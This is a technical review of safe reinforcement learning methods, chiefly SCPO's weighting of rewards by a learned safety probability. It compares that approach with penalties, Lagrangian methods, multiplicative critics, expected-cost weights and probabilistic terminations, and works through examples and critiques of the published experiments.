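The safety critic learns a discounted safety value like that of Li and colleagues, with a discount of 0.995, so it overstates safety when the danger is distant. If a run goes over budget 250 steps later (the full length of most runs in the experiments), the training target is 0.71 instead of 0. The weighting therefore only approximates the one in the identity. An exponent above 1 may offset some of the overstatement, since $0.71^4$ is about 0.26.

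A larger gap between the identity and the algorithm comes from step 5. The safety probability depends on what the policy does later, but the algorithm treats the weighted rewards as fixed numbers while it improves the policy. For example, a robot might earn 10 for delivering a parcel and then have to drive back past the vase for no further reward. Driving back fast breaks the vase in half of the runs, and driving slowly never breaks it. Deleting unsafe runs makes slow driving worth 10 and fast driving worth 5. In SCPO with $\beta = 0$, the risk lowers the weight on the delivery, which has already happened. No reward is left to lose on the way back, so both speeds have an advantage of zero and the robot never learns to slow down.

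Using the old policy's $q$ is not a true first-order approximation, as Mhamed and Gu call it, because it omits a first-order effect. A small change towards careful driving raises $q$, and with it the true objective, in proportion to the change. The cost term helps, since it penalizes breaking the vase. The omission also matters less in tasks that give rewards throughout the run, because a violation then cancels all later rewards.

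Mhamed and Gu also state that Lagrangian methods are a special case of SCPO, and that $\beta$ is a Lagrange multiplier when $k = 0$. This does not follow from their formula. At $k = 0$, the factor $q^k$ is 1, so the reward is unchanged, and $1-q^k$ is 0, so the cost term disappears. That leaves ordinary PPO with no safety constraint. The claim would hold better if the cost term lacked the factor $1-q^k$, as it does in an appendix, where they write the reward as $r\,q - \beta c$. With a general exponent, this reward would be $r\,q^k - \beta c$, which at $k = 0$ becomes $r - \beta c$, the penalty method. Even then, their $\beta$ stays fixed during training, unlike a Lagrange multiplier.

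### Experiments on five simulated tasks

Mhamed and Gu tested SCPO on four tasks in which the agent is a ball rolling on a plane for 250 steps. In Circle, it earns reward for moving clockwise at speed and incurs costs outside two boundary lines. In Gather, it earns a reward of 10 for each blue ball it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each red one. In Run, it earns reward for speed but has a speed limit. In Reach, it must get to a target without touching obstacles or forbidden zones.

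*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) provides both these tasks and the methods that SCPO is compared with. TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ignores safety, so its results give an idea of the highest possible return. TRPO-L and PDO adjust a Lagrange multiplier during training. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) calculates a new multiplier for every update. PCPO first improves the return and then moves the policy back towards the permitted region.

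The last column of the table gives the best return Gronauer measured among methods that met the cost limit, as a share of TRPO's return. The other columns show the settings for SCPO.

| Task | Cost limit | $k$ | $\beta$ | Reward bias | Best earlier method within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 25 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 | TRPO-L, 96% |
| Gather | 0.2 | 4 | 15 | 0.05 | PCPO, 85% |
| Run | 25 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | TRPO-L, 25% |
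| Reach | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | TRPO-L, 55% |
| CartSafe | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 | not tested |

Mhamed and Gu report that SCPO's final return was similar to that of the other methods on most tasks and clearly higher on Gather. They also report that its cost quickly fell below the limit, and that both the cost and its variation between runs stayed lower than for the other methods during training. Similar returns are unsurprising on Circle because TRPO-L had already reached 96% of the return possible without any limit.

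Circle and Reach used $\beta = 0$, so these two tasks tested the multiplication alone, and it did bring the cost down. Gather, the task with the best result, used the largest $\beta$, 15, so a red ball could take away up to 15, more than a blue ball brought in. The success on Gather may therefore owe as much to the penalty as to the weighting, and the experiments don't separate the two. Having to find a $\beta$ of 0 for one task and 15 for another also weakens the claim that SCPO balances reward and safety automatically, because it involves much the same guesswork as choosing a fixed penalty.

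The fifth task, CartSafe, tests a policy that starts out almost always unsafe. A cart has to keep a pole upright while staying within bounds, for up to 300 steps and with a cost limit of 1. (The printed formula assigns a cost when the cart is inside the bounds, which is probably a mistake.) SCPO first reduced the cost and then raised the return, which is the order the cost term should produce. The only comparison is with PPO, which ignores the cost.

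The results for all five tasks are learning curves, with no table of final scores. On the ball tasks, each curve is an average over four training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that determines their random choices. Curves like these can show that one method's cost drops below the limit before another's or that a large gap in return persists, but not the size of a small difference. The horizontal axis has no label because SCPO collected slightly larger batches than the other methods, so a reader can't work out how many steps of experience a method needed. A reader also can't learn much from average cost about the share of runs that go over budget, which is what SCPO's critic estimates.

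The earlier methods limit the average cost over many runs. On Gather, their limit of 0.2 allows an average of one red ball in every five runs, but SCPO's critic treats any run with a red ball as unsafe. SCPO's lower cost partly reflects this stricter definition, which also makes its higher return on Gather more impressive.

Mhamed and Gu's comparison of costs during training also favours SCPO because nobody had tuned the competing methods to keep those costs low. For each method and task, Gronauer searched over a grid of settings and kept the one with the best return among those that met the limit at the end of training. He deliberately ignored violations before that point.

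Four is also a small number of seeds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of TRPO with identical settings on a simulated running task. When the runs were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves differed by a statistically significant amount. Tuning for each task makes results less reliable still, because the setting that scores best over a few runs owes part of its score to luck. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with ten or fewer seeds, this bias was several times larger when settings were tuned for each task than when one setting was used for all tasks. The bias affects both sides of the comparison here, since Gronauer also tuned for each task over four seeds.

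### Later comparisons

Independent tests of SCPO are hard to find. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) introduces a different algorithm with the same abbreviation, designed to avoid relying on a safety critic to correct the policy's actions. A result for "SCPO" in a later paper may therefore refer to either algorithm.

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared seven safe reinforcement learning methods on eight simulated tasks. They mostly used ten seeds, after finding that the uncertainty in the results shrinks quickly up to about five seeds and slowly after that. No method was best on all tasks. The comparison did not include SCPO, but it did include a version of PPO with the remaining budget in the state.

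The closest relative of SCPO is a method by Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Safety Modulation*. They also multiply the reward by a weight from a safety critic, but their critic predicts the expected future cost instead of the probability of staying within budget. With their settings and a budget of 25, the weight is close to

$$1 - 3^{\,C - 25},$$

where $C$ is the cost so far plus the predicted future cost. The weight is nearly 1 for an expected total of 20, about 0.67 for 24, and 0 for 25. Above the budget it turns negative, so a reward becomes a punishment.

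The two weights can differ considerably. SCPO keeps the full reward of a run that is certain to end at a cost of 24, because its safety probability is 1, but Zhang and Guo's method takes away a third. If a run has a 10% chance of a cost of 200 and otherwise costs nothing, the expected cost is 20, so their weight hardly reduces the reward, while SCPO multiplies it by $0.9^k$. Their method therefore suits a limit on average cost, and SCPO suits a limit on how often runs exceed the budget.

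Zhang and Guo tested their method on six tasks from *Safety Gym*, with three runs each. It kept the average cost close to the limit and earned more reward than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on all six. They did not compare it with SCPO, but one of their experiments is relevant to the parcel example. Their update approximately accounts for how a change in the policy changes the weights. When they instead treated the weights as fixed, as SCPO does, the reward rose much more slowly on both tasks they tried and varied more between runs.

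## How the weighting changes the incentive to take unsafe actions

The exponent $k$ determines how much extra reward makes a risk worthwhile. Mhamed and Gu illustrate this with an agent that chooses once between a risky action, which breaks the constraint half the time, and a safe action, which never does. Their published advantages imply a reward of 200 for the risky action and 20 for the safe one.

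### The break-even exponent

The agent starts out choosing each action half the time, so the advantage of the risky action is half the difference between the two weighted rewards, or $(200 \times 0.5^k - 20)/2$.

| Exponent $k$ | Weighted reward, risky action | Weighted reward, safe action | Advantage of the risky action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 20 | 90 |
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 20 | −3.75 |
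| 8 | 0.8 | 20 | −9.6 |
| infinite | 0 | 20 | −10 |

At $k = 1$ the agent still learns to take the risk, and at $k = 4$ it learns to avoid it. The change comes where the two weighted rewards are equal. If the risky action has reward $r_1$ and safety probability $q_1$, and the safer one has $r_2$ and $q_2$, the break-even exponent is

$$k^* = \frac{\ln(r_1/r_2)}{\ln(q_2/q_1)}, \qquad \text{here } \frac{\ln(200/20)}{\ln(1/0.5)} \approx 3.3.$$

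In a second example from the same paper, no action is fully safe. The rewards are the same and the risky action still has a safety probability of 0.5, but the other action now has only 0.7. The break-even exponent rises to $\ln 10 / \ln 1.4$, or about 6.8. The exponents in Mhamed and Gu's experiments ranged from 2 to 5, so even the largest would be too small here, though it would be enough for the first example. To choose $k$ in advance, a designer would have to know roughly how dangerous the unsafe actions are and how large their rewards are.

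Mhamed and Gu recommend $k = 8$ for the second example. The agent then slightly prefers the safer action, since the risky action's advantage is −0.18, compared with 90 at $k = 0$. A larger exponent hardly helps, because the safer action's advantage peaks at about 0.21 near $k = 9$ and then falls as both weighted rewards approach zero. At an infinite exponent the agent has no preference. When every option carries a substantial risk, an exponent large enough to rank the options correctly also shrinks the difference between them, which small errors in the value estimates can then hide.

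### A rare disaster

The weighting makes risky actions less rewarding but does not forbid them. An agent that can choose a fully safe action will still choose a risky one if its reward is more than $1/q^k$ times as large. The table shows how much extra reward this requires.

| Probability of a violation | Extra reward needed at $k = 1$ | At $k = 4$ | At $k = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1,500% | 25,500% |
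| 10% | 11% | 52% | 132% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

As the exponent grows, the penalty for large risks rises quickly, but the penalty for small ones stays low. Suppose a delivery robot can save time by crossing a railway line, which earns it 1% more reward but carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision with a train. The weighted reward for crossing is $1.01 \times 0.999^k$ times that of the safe route, so crossing scores higher until $k$ reaches 10. It would score higher at every exponent in Mhamed and Gu's experiments. At $k = 10$, an action with a 50% risk would need a reward more than 1,000 times as large as the safe one, so an exponent high enough to rule out the crossing also comes close to banning larger risks.

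Without SCPO's cost term, the calculation would be the same if the violation were a scratch on the robot's paint.

In a longer run, an accident also cancels later rewards, which makes the risk less attractive. Suppose each of 250 steps offers a reward of 1 for a safe action or 1.01 for one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a violation, with $k = 1$ and no discount. Early in the run, the agent chooses the safe action because the other would put more than 200 later rewards at risk for an extra 0.01. Near the end, few rewards remain, and if the algorithm treats the weights as fixed, as SCPO does, the risk becomes worthwhile on the last nine steps.

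If the algorithm deleted all the rewards of an unsafe run, the risk would never be worthwhile, even on the last step, because an accident there would cancel the 249 rewards already earned. The parcel example showed the same flaw.

### Rewards that arrive after the danger has passed

In the limit of an infinite exponent, only rewards with $q = 1$ still count. Mhamed and Gu state as a theorem that, in this limit, the policy with the highest weighted return never breaks the constraint if no reward is negative. They argue in a single sentence that the agent can obtain reward only by behaving safely.

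The paper's second example is an exception to the theorem. No policy there is fully safe, so at an infinite exponent all policies tie at zero, and the best policy can't be a safe one. Assuming that some fully safe policy earns more than zero would rule out this case. But the theorem is false even with this assumption, as a small change to the first example shows.

Let the risky action pay nothing at once. Half the time it breaks the constraint, and the agent gets nothing more. The other half of the time it leads to a safe state, where the agent collects 200. The safe action still pays 20. Without discounting, the weighted value of the gamble is

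$$0 \times 0.5^k + 0.5 \times 200 \times 1^k = 100.$$

The factor $0.5^k$ applies at the moment of danger, when there is no reward to reduce. By the time the agent collects the 200, the danger has passed and the safety probability is 1. The gamble is therefore worth 100 for every exponent, including an infinite one, and the best policy takes it and fails half the time. The theorem's argument does not cover agents that survive a large risk by luck and are perfectly safe when they earn their reward.

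The household robot from the first section has the same problem. Suppose that touching anything counts as a violation. The short way past the vase fails in 20% of runs and the long way around the sofa in 5%. All the reward comes at the dock, when both dangers are over. With the discounted returns of 6.56 and 4.30, the two routes are worth

$$0.8 \times 6.56 \approx 5.25 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.95 \times 4.30 \approx 4.09,$$

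whatever the exponent. A designer who raises $k$ to protect the vase achieves nothing, whereas a penalty of more than about 15 per touch makes the robot take the long way.

SCPO's published experiments barely test this weakness. In Circle and Run, for example, most of the reward arrives while there is still danger ahead. A task that gives reward only on completion would be a harder test. A possible fix is to weight each reward by the lowest safety probability since the start of the run. The state would then have to include that minimum. With this change, the delayed gamble would be worth $100 \times 0.5^k$, which is less than the safe action from $k = 2.3$ upwards.

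### When failure is almost certain

Multiplying a positive reward by $q^k$ can reduce it to zero but can't make it negative, so an agent that is about to fail has almost no incentive to choose one action over another. Suppose a robot is sliding towards a glass door. If it brakes, it has a 1% chance of stopping in time, and if it doesn't, the chance is 0.1%. Let the reward for the current step be 10 either way. At $k = 1$ the weighted rewards are 0.1 and 0.01. At $k = 4$ they are about $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-11}$. Braking still has the higher weighted reward, but the difference is too small for any critic trained on ordinary rewards to detect. Braking would also make the collision gentler, but the weighted reward doesn't account for this.

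After a violation, the weight is zero. SCPO's version for the Circle task has no cost term and a budget of 25. If the agent goes over budget after 100 of the 250 steps, its weighted reward is zero for the remaining 150 or so steps, whether it returns to the permitted area or stays outside. The total cost of the run could reach 175. The agent may well behave better than that, because the same network controls it before and after the violation, and training has taught the network to stay in the permitted area while some of the budget remains.

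The cost term in SCPO solves this problem, and RESPO, the reachability method described earlier, has a similar term. The penalty method doesn't have this problem as long as it penalizes every unit of cost, because each further violation then lowers the return.

### Weighting compared with a penalty

In the example with rewards of 200 and 20, a designer could deduct a penalty $p$ for each violation instead of weighting the rewards. The risky action is then worth $200 - 0.5p$ on average, so the agent prefers the safe one if $p$ is above 360. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, the penalty has to rise to 3,600. The weighting needs no adjustment, because the break-even exponent depends only on the ratio of the rewards, which is still 10 to 1. SCPO does need adjustment when it uses its cost term, because the penalty $\beta$ has to grow with the rewards. If the designer instead adds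 a constant to all rewards, the penalty can stay at 360 because the difference between the rewards is unchanged, but the break-even exponent changes because the ratio does.

For small risks the two methods are nearly equivalent. If an action has a small probability $x$ of a violation, then

$$r\,(1-x)^k \approx r - x\,(k\,r),$$

which is what a penalty of $k$ times the action's own reward would give. On the railway crossing, with rewards of 101 and 100, a penalty has to exceed 1,000 to outweigh the extra reward. This is about ten times the reward, in agreement with the break-even exponent of 10. Under the weighting, a violation becomes more expensive as the reward for risking it grows, while a fixed penalty stays the same.

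With either the weighting or the penalty, a large enough reward can still make a risky action worth taking. At $k = 4$, an action with a 50% risk is better than a safe action with a reward of 20 if its own reward is above 320. With a penalty of 400, the threshold is 220.

The two methods differ more when the risk is large. A penalty can push an action's value below zero, and an agent that can safely do nothing will then prefer to do so. The household robot stayed at the door once the penalty was above 86. Under the weighting, an action with a positive reward and any chance of staying safe always has a value above zero. This avoids producing an agent that refuses to move, but it also means that no finite exponent can make the agent reject a reckless action if the only alternative has a value of exactly zero.

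### When a finite penalty is enough

If the agent can avoid failure with certainty, a penalty can do more than set how much extra reward justifies a risk of failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) studies when the best policy for a penalized reward is also the best among all safe policies. Its central concept is the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. From any state outside the kernel, the agent will eventually fail whatever it does. For example, a robot that has driven off a shelf is already outside the kernel before it hits the floor.

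They prove that a finite threshold exists above which every penalty makes all optimal policies safe. These policies also earn the most reward that any safe policy can earn, so a penalty far above the threshold does no harm in theory. The proof assumes that each action has only one possible outcome, that rewards are bounded and discounted, and that failure follows within a fixed maximum time $T$ once the agent has left the viability kernel. It also assumes that the designer accepts no risk at all. For a system in continuous time, where a reward at time $t$ counts with a factor $e^{-t/\tau}$, the threshold is

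$$p^* = (R\,\tau - V_{\min})\,e^{T/\tau} - R\,\tau.$$

Here $R$ is the largest reward per unit of time outside the viability kernel, and $V_{\min}$ is the lowest value of the best safe policy across states inside the kernel. The penalty has to outweigh the reward that the agent might collect at rate $R$ on the way to failure, even though discounting reduces the penalty by the time it arrives.

In the shelf example by Massiani and colleagues, the threshold grows quickly with the length of the fall. A deliberately bad reward function deducts 1 per unit of time while the robot is on the shelf and adds 1 per unit while it falls. The robot can escape the deduction by driving to the far end of the shelf, which takes 5 units of time from the ledge. With $\tau = 1$, this safe plan has a value of about −0.99 at the ledge. Falling earns $1 - e^{-T}$ and then incurs the penalty, discounted to $p\,e^{-T}$.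 The safe plan is better if $p$ is above $1.99\,e^T - 1$, which is 4.4 for a fall of 1 unit of time, 39 for 3 units and 295 for 5. A designer can keep the penalty lower by applying it as early as possible, for instance when the robot leaves the shelf.

In a less artificial example, a simulated satellite should hold a certain distance from a planet. It earns a reward of 1 whenever it is close to that distance, even if it is already moving too fast to avoid crashing or losing radio contact. Massiani and colleagues needed a penalty of 111 to make the optimal policy safe everywhere. When the satellite earned reward only for reaching a stable orbit at the right distance, any penalty above zero was enough.

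Under these conditions the weighting does at least as well if no reward is negative and some safe policy earns more than zero. With no randomness, every plan either certainly breaks the constraint or certainly doesn't. An exponent of 1 removes all reward from plans that break it and leaves the rewards of other plans unchanged, so the designer has no threshold to calculate. The satellite's rewards in doomed states would be weighted to zero, because the probability of staying safe there is zero under every policy. These results require an accurate estimate of $q$ without discounting.

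### Penalties when outcomes depend on chance

Massiani and colleagues show that their result no longer holds if the designer accepts some risk. In their example, an agent can stay where it is for no reward or take a reward of 1 and fail, and the limit allows it to fail 10% of the time. Because of heavy discounting, the break-even penalty is 10. The agent always takes the reward if the penalty is below 10, never takes it if the penalty is above 10, and has no preference at exactly 10, so no penalty makes it fail the permitted 10% of the time.

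The exponent has a similar limitation. In the example with rewards of 200 and 20, the best policy always takes the 50% risk when the exponent is below the break-even value and never takes it when the exponent is above that value. The designer of an SCPO agent sets a cost budget for each run, but $k$ is not a limit on how often a run may exceed it.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, calculate a sufficient penalty for tasks in which outcomes depend on chance. They consider tasks without discounting in which every run ends, either safely or in an unsafe final state. If rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, they replace the reward for reaching an unsafe state with a number below

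$$\min\Big(r_{\min},\ (r_{\min} - r_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big).$$

$D$ is the longest expected duration of a run under any policy that is sure to finish. $C$ measures how much control the agent has. For a single choice between two actions, $C$ is the difference between their safety probabilities. With such a penalty, the optimal policy has the lowest achievable probability of ending unsafely, whatever the other rewards are, though that probability may still be well above zero.

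For the choice between 200 and 20, $D$ is 1 and $C$ is 0.5, so the formula gives −360, which is stricter than necessary. In a failed run this value replaces the 200, so anything below −160 would make the safe action better. This contradicts Nangue Tasse and colleagues' claim that every value milder than the formula's leads to an unsafe policy. But the formula correctly shows why rare disasters need such large penalties. On the railway crossing, $C$ is 0.001, so the formula gives −1,000 for a difference in reward of 1.

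In practice nobody knows $D$ and $C$, so their algorithm uses the difference between the highest and lowest values the critic has estimated so far as an estimate. They tested it on a navigation task from *Safety Gym* in which any collision ended the run. Over ten training runs, it had far fewer failures than Constrained Policy Optimization or a Lagrangian method, although both had a cost limit of zero, but it also earned less reward. Because the estimate leaves out $C$, it can start much too low when the agent has little control over the danger. It grows as accidents lower the critic's values.

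Many algorithms reward the agent for randomness by adding a bonus for the policy's entropy, which is higher the more evenly the policy spreads its choices. The best policy then gives every action some probability, even a disastrous one. Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) prove in *Viability of Future Actions* that no finite penalty makes such a policy completely safe. However, a large enough penalty can bring the probability of each unsafe action as close to zero as the designer likes, and above a finite threshold the policy's most likely action is always safe. The required penalty grows with the temperature, the number that sets the size of the bonus.

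An entropy bonus further limits how much the weighting can discourage risk. In a single choice, the best policy with this bonus gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{v/\alpha}$, where $v$ is the action's value and $\alpha$ is the temperature. Even an infinite exponent lowers the risky action's value only to 0, while the safe action is worth 20, so at a temperature of 20 the agent would still take the risk 27% of the time. At the same temperature, a penalty of 1,000 lowers the risky action's value to −300 and its probability to about 1 in 9 million. Mhamed and Gu used much smaller entropy bonuses, with factors between 0.001 and 0.01, which would have no noticeable effect in this example. They could still matter for an agent close to failure, because its weighted rewards are smaller than the bonus.

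## Weighting values, budgets and terminations instead of single rewards

SCPO multiplies each reward by a safety probability and runs an ordinary learning algorithm on the result. Other methods apply the weight to a whole predicted return, weight the reward by an expected cost instead of a probability, or scale down everything that follows a violation. These choices affect which risks are worthwhile for the agent.

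### Two critics and one product

Bührer, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiplicative Value Function for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, train two critics and multiply their outputs. The reward critic estimates the constraint-free return $\hat Q_R(s,a)$, and the safety critic estimates the violation probability. On a scale where the lowest return is zero, the value that guides the policy is

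$$Q_{\text{mult}}(s,a) = \hat Q_R(s,a)\,\big(1 - Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a)\big).$$

They split the value in two because neural networks have trouble fitting sharp drops. Suppose the household robot earns 10 at the dock and loses 100 for touching the vase. Over most of the room, a position's value changes gradually with its distance to the dock. Near the vase, it can fall from about 6 to almost −100 within a few centimetres, because on one side the robot can still avoid the vase and on the other it is certain to hit it. A single network tends to smooth out this drop, so it undervalues safe positions near the vase or overvalues unsafe ones. The squared errors there are also so large that they dominate training.

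With two critics, the reward critic never has to learn the drop, and the safety critic only has to predict whether a violation will occur. The violation probability still jumps from near 0 to near 1 at the same place, but a network with a sigmoid output can easily represent that jump, and the size of the jump doesn't depend on a hand-chosen penalty.

Bührer and colleagues built the product into two standard algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and PPO. SAC learns from stored experience and adds an entropy bonus to the reward. In their version, the policy maximizes $Q_{\text{mult}}$ plus this bonus. PPO needs an advantage, which they compute in three ways. The simplest is $Q_{\text{mult}}(s,a) - V_{\text{mult}}(s)$, where $V_{\text{mult}}$ is the corresponding product for a state. The second is a variant that calculates the action's risk from what happened in the step and the safety critic's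 estimate for the next state. The third is the usual one-step comparison, $r + \gamma V_{\text{mult}}(s') - V_{\text{mult}}(s)$, which leaves the immediate reward unweighted. If an action earns 10 and causes a crash, the 10 therefore counts toward the advantage in the one-step comparison but not in the difference of products.

They tested the method in four environments, including a lunar landing game with an added safety constraint and navigation tasks where the robot relied on images or raw laser-scanner readings. They report that training was more stable and needed less experience, and that the value estimates matched the positions of the obstacles better. They also trained a policy in simulation for a wheeled robot, then ran it without further training on a real one in a cluttered room with moving objects and people. This shows that the policy works outside the simulator, but not how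 often it collides.

### An average return times an average probability

Bührer and colleagues leave the theoretical justification of the product to future work. The product needs one because multiplying the average return by the average safety probability is not the same as averaging the returns with unsafe runs counted as zero.

| Policy | Half of the runs | The other half | Product of the averages | Average with unsafe runs at zero |
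|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | earn 100 and break the constraint | earn 0 safely | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 0 |
| Careful | earn 100 safely | earn 0 and break the constraint | 50 × 0.5 = 25 | 50 |

The product is 25 for both. In general, with $R$ for the return and $f$ equal to 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one,

$$E[R f] = E[R]\,E[f] + \mathrm{Cov}(R, f).$$

The product leaves out the covariance, which is negative when the runs with higher returns are the ones that break the constraint. It therefore overestimates a policy's value when riskier behavior brings higher returns.

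The error would disappear if the reward critic estimated the average return of the safe runs only, because multiplying that average by the probability of a safe run gives $E[Rf]$ exactly. For the reckless policy, this is $0 \times 0.5 = 0$. "Constraint-free return" could conceivably mean this average, but it more naturally means what the agent would earn if there were no constraint, and Bührer and colleagues contrast the "constraint-free" critic with a "probabilistic" one for safety. Under the more natural reading, nothing in the training corrects for the covariance.

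An algorithm that learns from single steps also can't train on safe runs only just by discarding the steps with a violation. Suppose the reckless policy collects its reward of 100 in one step and breaks the constraint in the next. The step with the reward stays in the data, so the estimate at the start is still 50. To correct this, the algorithm would have to weight each remaining step in proportion to the probability that what follows it is safe.

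The error can mislead the agent. Suppose the robot can either collect 20 safely or enter a corridor. At the end of the corridor, its policy half the time chooses a reckless action that earns 100, and otherwise chooses a safe action that earns 0. The corridor's product is 25, which is more than 20, so the robot enters it, although its safe return there is 0. At the end of the corridor, both actions have a product of 0, the reckless one because it is certain to break the constraint and the safe one because it earns nothing. SAC therefore favors neither, and its entropy bonus keeps the policy at half and half. In PPO, the difference of products gives both actions an advantage of −25, although the advantages of a policy's actions should average zero. The one-step comparison is worse because, without discounting, it gives +75 to the reckless action and −25 to the safe one.

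If the safe action at the end of the corridor earned even 1, its product would be higher than the reckless action's, and SAC would learn to choose it. The error would then shrink as the policy became less random. Training doesn't remove randomness in the environment, though. If a slippery floor determines whether the robot rushes through at high speed and hits something or crawls and arrives late, the covariance remains however good the policy becomes.

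Mhamed and Gu largely avoid the problem because they multiply one reward at a time. The state and action usually determine the reward, so it can't be correlated with later random events.

### Other weights for the reward

The weight of Zhang and Guo, which compares an expected total cost with a budget $d$, has the exact form

$$w(C) = \frac{b^d}{b^d - 1}\,\big(1 - b^{\,C-d}\big),$$

where $C$ is again the cost so far plus the predicted future cost. The fraction in front makes the weight exactly 1 at a cost of zero, and with a base $b$ of 3 and a budget of 25 it is otherwise negligible. The formula is a smooth stand-in for a simple rule, which keeps the reward unchanged while the expected total is within budget and replaces it with a large negative number otherwise. Zhang and Guo want a smooth function so that the algorithm can calculate how a change in the policy affects the weight.

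| Expected total cost | Base 2 | Base 3 | Base 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 26 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 30 | −31 | −242 | −1,023 |

Zhang and Guo cap the predicted future cost at the budget of 25 to keep the numbers from becoming too large. At the start of a run, when no cost has accumulated, the expected total therefore can't exceed 25 and the weight can't be negative, even for an action that is certain to lead to a cost of 200. Once the run has accumulated a cost of 10, the same prediction gives a weight of about −59,000.

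The critic also predicts costs only a short way ahead. Suppose a robot has a steady cost of 0.1 per step in a run of 1,000 steps, for a total of 100 against a budget of 25. With the discount of 0.99 used in the experiments, the predicted future cost at the start is only 10. To prevent overestimates, the training loss includes an extra term, 0.1 times the square of the prediction. If the algorithm treats the target as fixed in each update, as is usual, this term divides every prediction by 1.1. The reduction compounds from step to step, as if the discount were 0.9, and the prediction falls to about 0.9. The weight then reaches zero only after about 240 steps, when the robot has used 24 of its 25 units. Zhang and Guo criticize earlier methods for reacting to accumulated cost and ignoring future violations, but with their own settings, their method does nearly the same when costs are slow and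 steady.

Their experiments used a simple robot on four tasks (reaching a goal, a harder version with more obstacles, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and a car on the two goal tasks. Each method trained for 10 million steps. Their own method started with a looser budget, because an untrained critic might otherwise penalize the agent so heavily that it could not explore. This budget fell steadily from 50 to 25 over the first 1.5 million steps. With the budget fixed at 25, the reward was much lower early in training on the easier goal task, and lower and more variable between runs on the harder one.

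Ordinary PPO and Constrained Policy Optimization went far over the budget on all six tasks. They also earned more reward on some of them, which isn't surprising because they ignore or break the limit. CPQ kept roughly to the budget but earned less than the new method. It is a weak competitor here because it was designed to learn from a fixed dataset, and Zhang and Guo adapted it to learn by trial and error. They also compared the three bases in the table above on the two goal tasks, where higher bases kept the cost closer to the limit but earned slightly less reward.

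Honari, Tamizi and Najjaran (2024), in *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, combine a violation probability with a penalty. They multiply a positive reward by $1 - \lambda Q_{\text{risk}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the weighting, use a different factor for negative rewards, and replace the reward with a fixed $-C$ if the action leads to a violation. They prove that every safe action has a higher value than every unsafe one if $\lambda$ satisfies a certain inequality. Much like the earlier proof that a finite penalty suffices, theirs assumes that violations don't depend on chance and that a doomed agent fails within a fixed number of steps. In two of seven simulated tasks, their method had both the best return and the fewest failures. In the other five, it did clearly better on one of these measures and about as well as the best competitors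 on the other. The six competing methods included SQRL and *Recovery RL*, but Honari and colleagues ran both without the preliminary training they normally rely on. Another of the six, SAC with the penalty $-C$ but no weighting, is a fairer comparison. Their method beat this version of SAC on both measures in the two tasks where their method ranked first on both.

### Ending the run at random

An algorithm can also take reward away without a safety critic, by ending the run. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021), the run ends at the first violation, so the agent loses all the reward it could have received afterwards. This is too harsh for a robot with dozens of constraints, because an untrained walking robot breaks at least one of them in nearly every step and so never gets any reward to learn from.

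Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, make the ending a matter of probability. (CaT is short for Constraints as Terminations.) A violation at step $t$ ends the run with a probability $\delta_t$ that grows with its severity. The algorithm doesn't actually draw a random number or reset the robot. It multiplies the reward of that step and all later ones by $1-\delta_t$, which has the same average effect. The agent maximizes

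$$E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,(1-\delta_0)(1-\delta_1)\cdots(1-\delta_t)\; r_t\Big].$$

Implementing CaT in PPO takes a few lines of code. The algorithm multiplies each recorded reward by $1-\delta$ and replaces the end-of-run marker, normally 0 or 1, with $\delta$. The ordinary critic then learns the expected return from each state with these changes applied. Because the multiplication happens within each run, before the critic averages over runs, CaT avoids the problem with the product of two averages.

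The main difference from SCPO is that the agent keeps whatever it earned before the violation. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 in each of five steps and has a 40% chance of a violation in the third. A violation always ends the run, there is no discount, and the exponent is 1. The table shows how much each step contributes to the average return.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
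|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| SCPO | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

If a safe route earned 3.4, an agent trained with terminations would take the risky route, and an SCPO agent would take the safe one. The later the danger comes in a run, the larger the gap between the values the two methods give the risky route. If the 40% risk were in the last step, that route would be worth 4.6 with termination and still 3.0 in SCPO. Termination favors the reckless policy from the previous table even more if the policy earns its 100 before the violation, because it then keeps the full reward and averages 50.

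For each constraint $i$, the termination probability depends on how far the robot exceeds the limit. If $c_i^+$ is the excess, which is 0 within the limit, then

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i\,\min\!\Big(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\,1\Big).$$

Here $c_i^{\max}$ is a moving average of the largest recent excess, and $p_i$ is the highest termination probability the constraint can cause. Chane-Sane and colleagues set $p_i$ to 1 for constraints the robot should never break, such as knee collisions with the ground. For the others, $p_i$ rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. If a motor with a torque limit of 3 newton-metres applies 4, $c_i^{\max}$ is 2 and $p_i = 0.25$, the termination probability is 0.125. If the violation continued at this level for ten steps, about a quarter of the later reward would remain.

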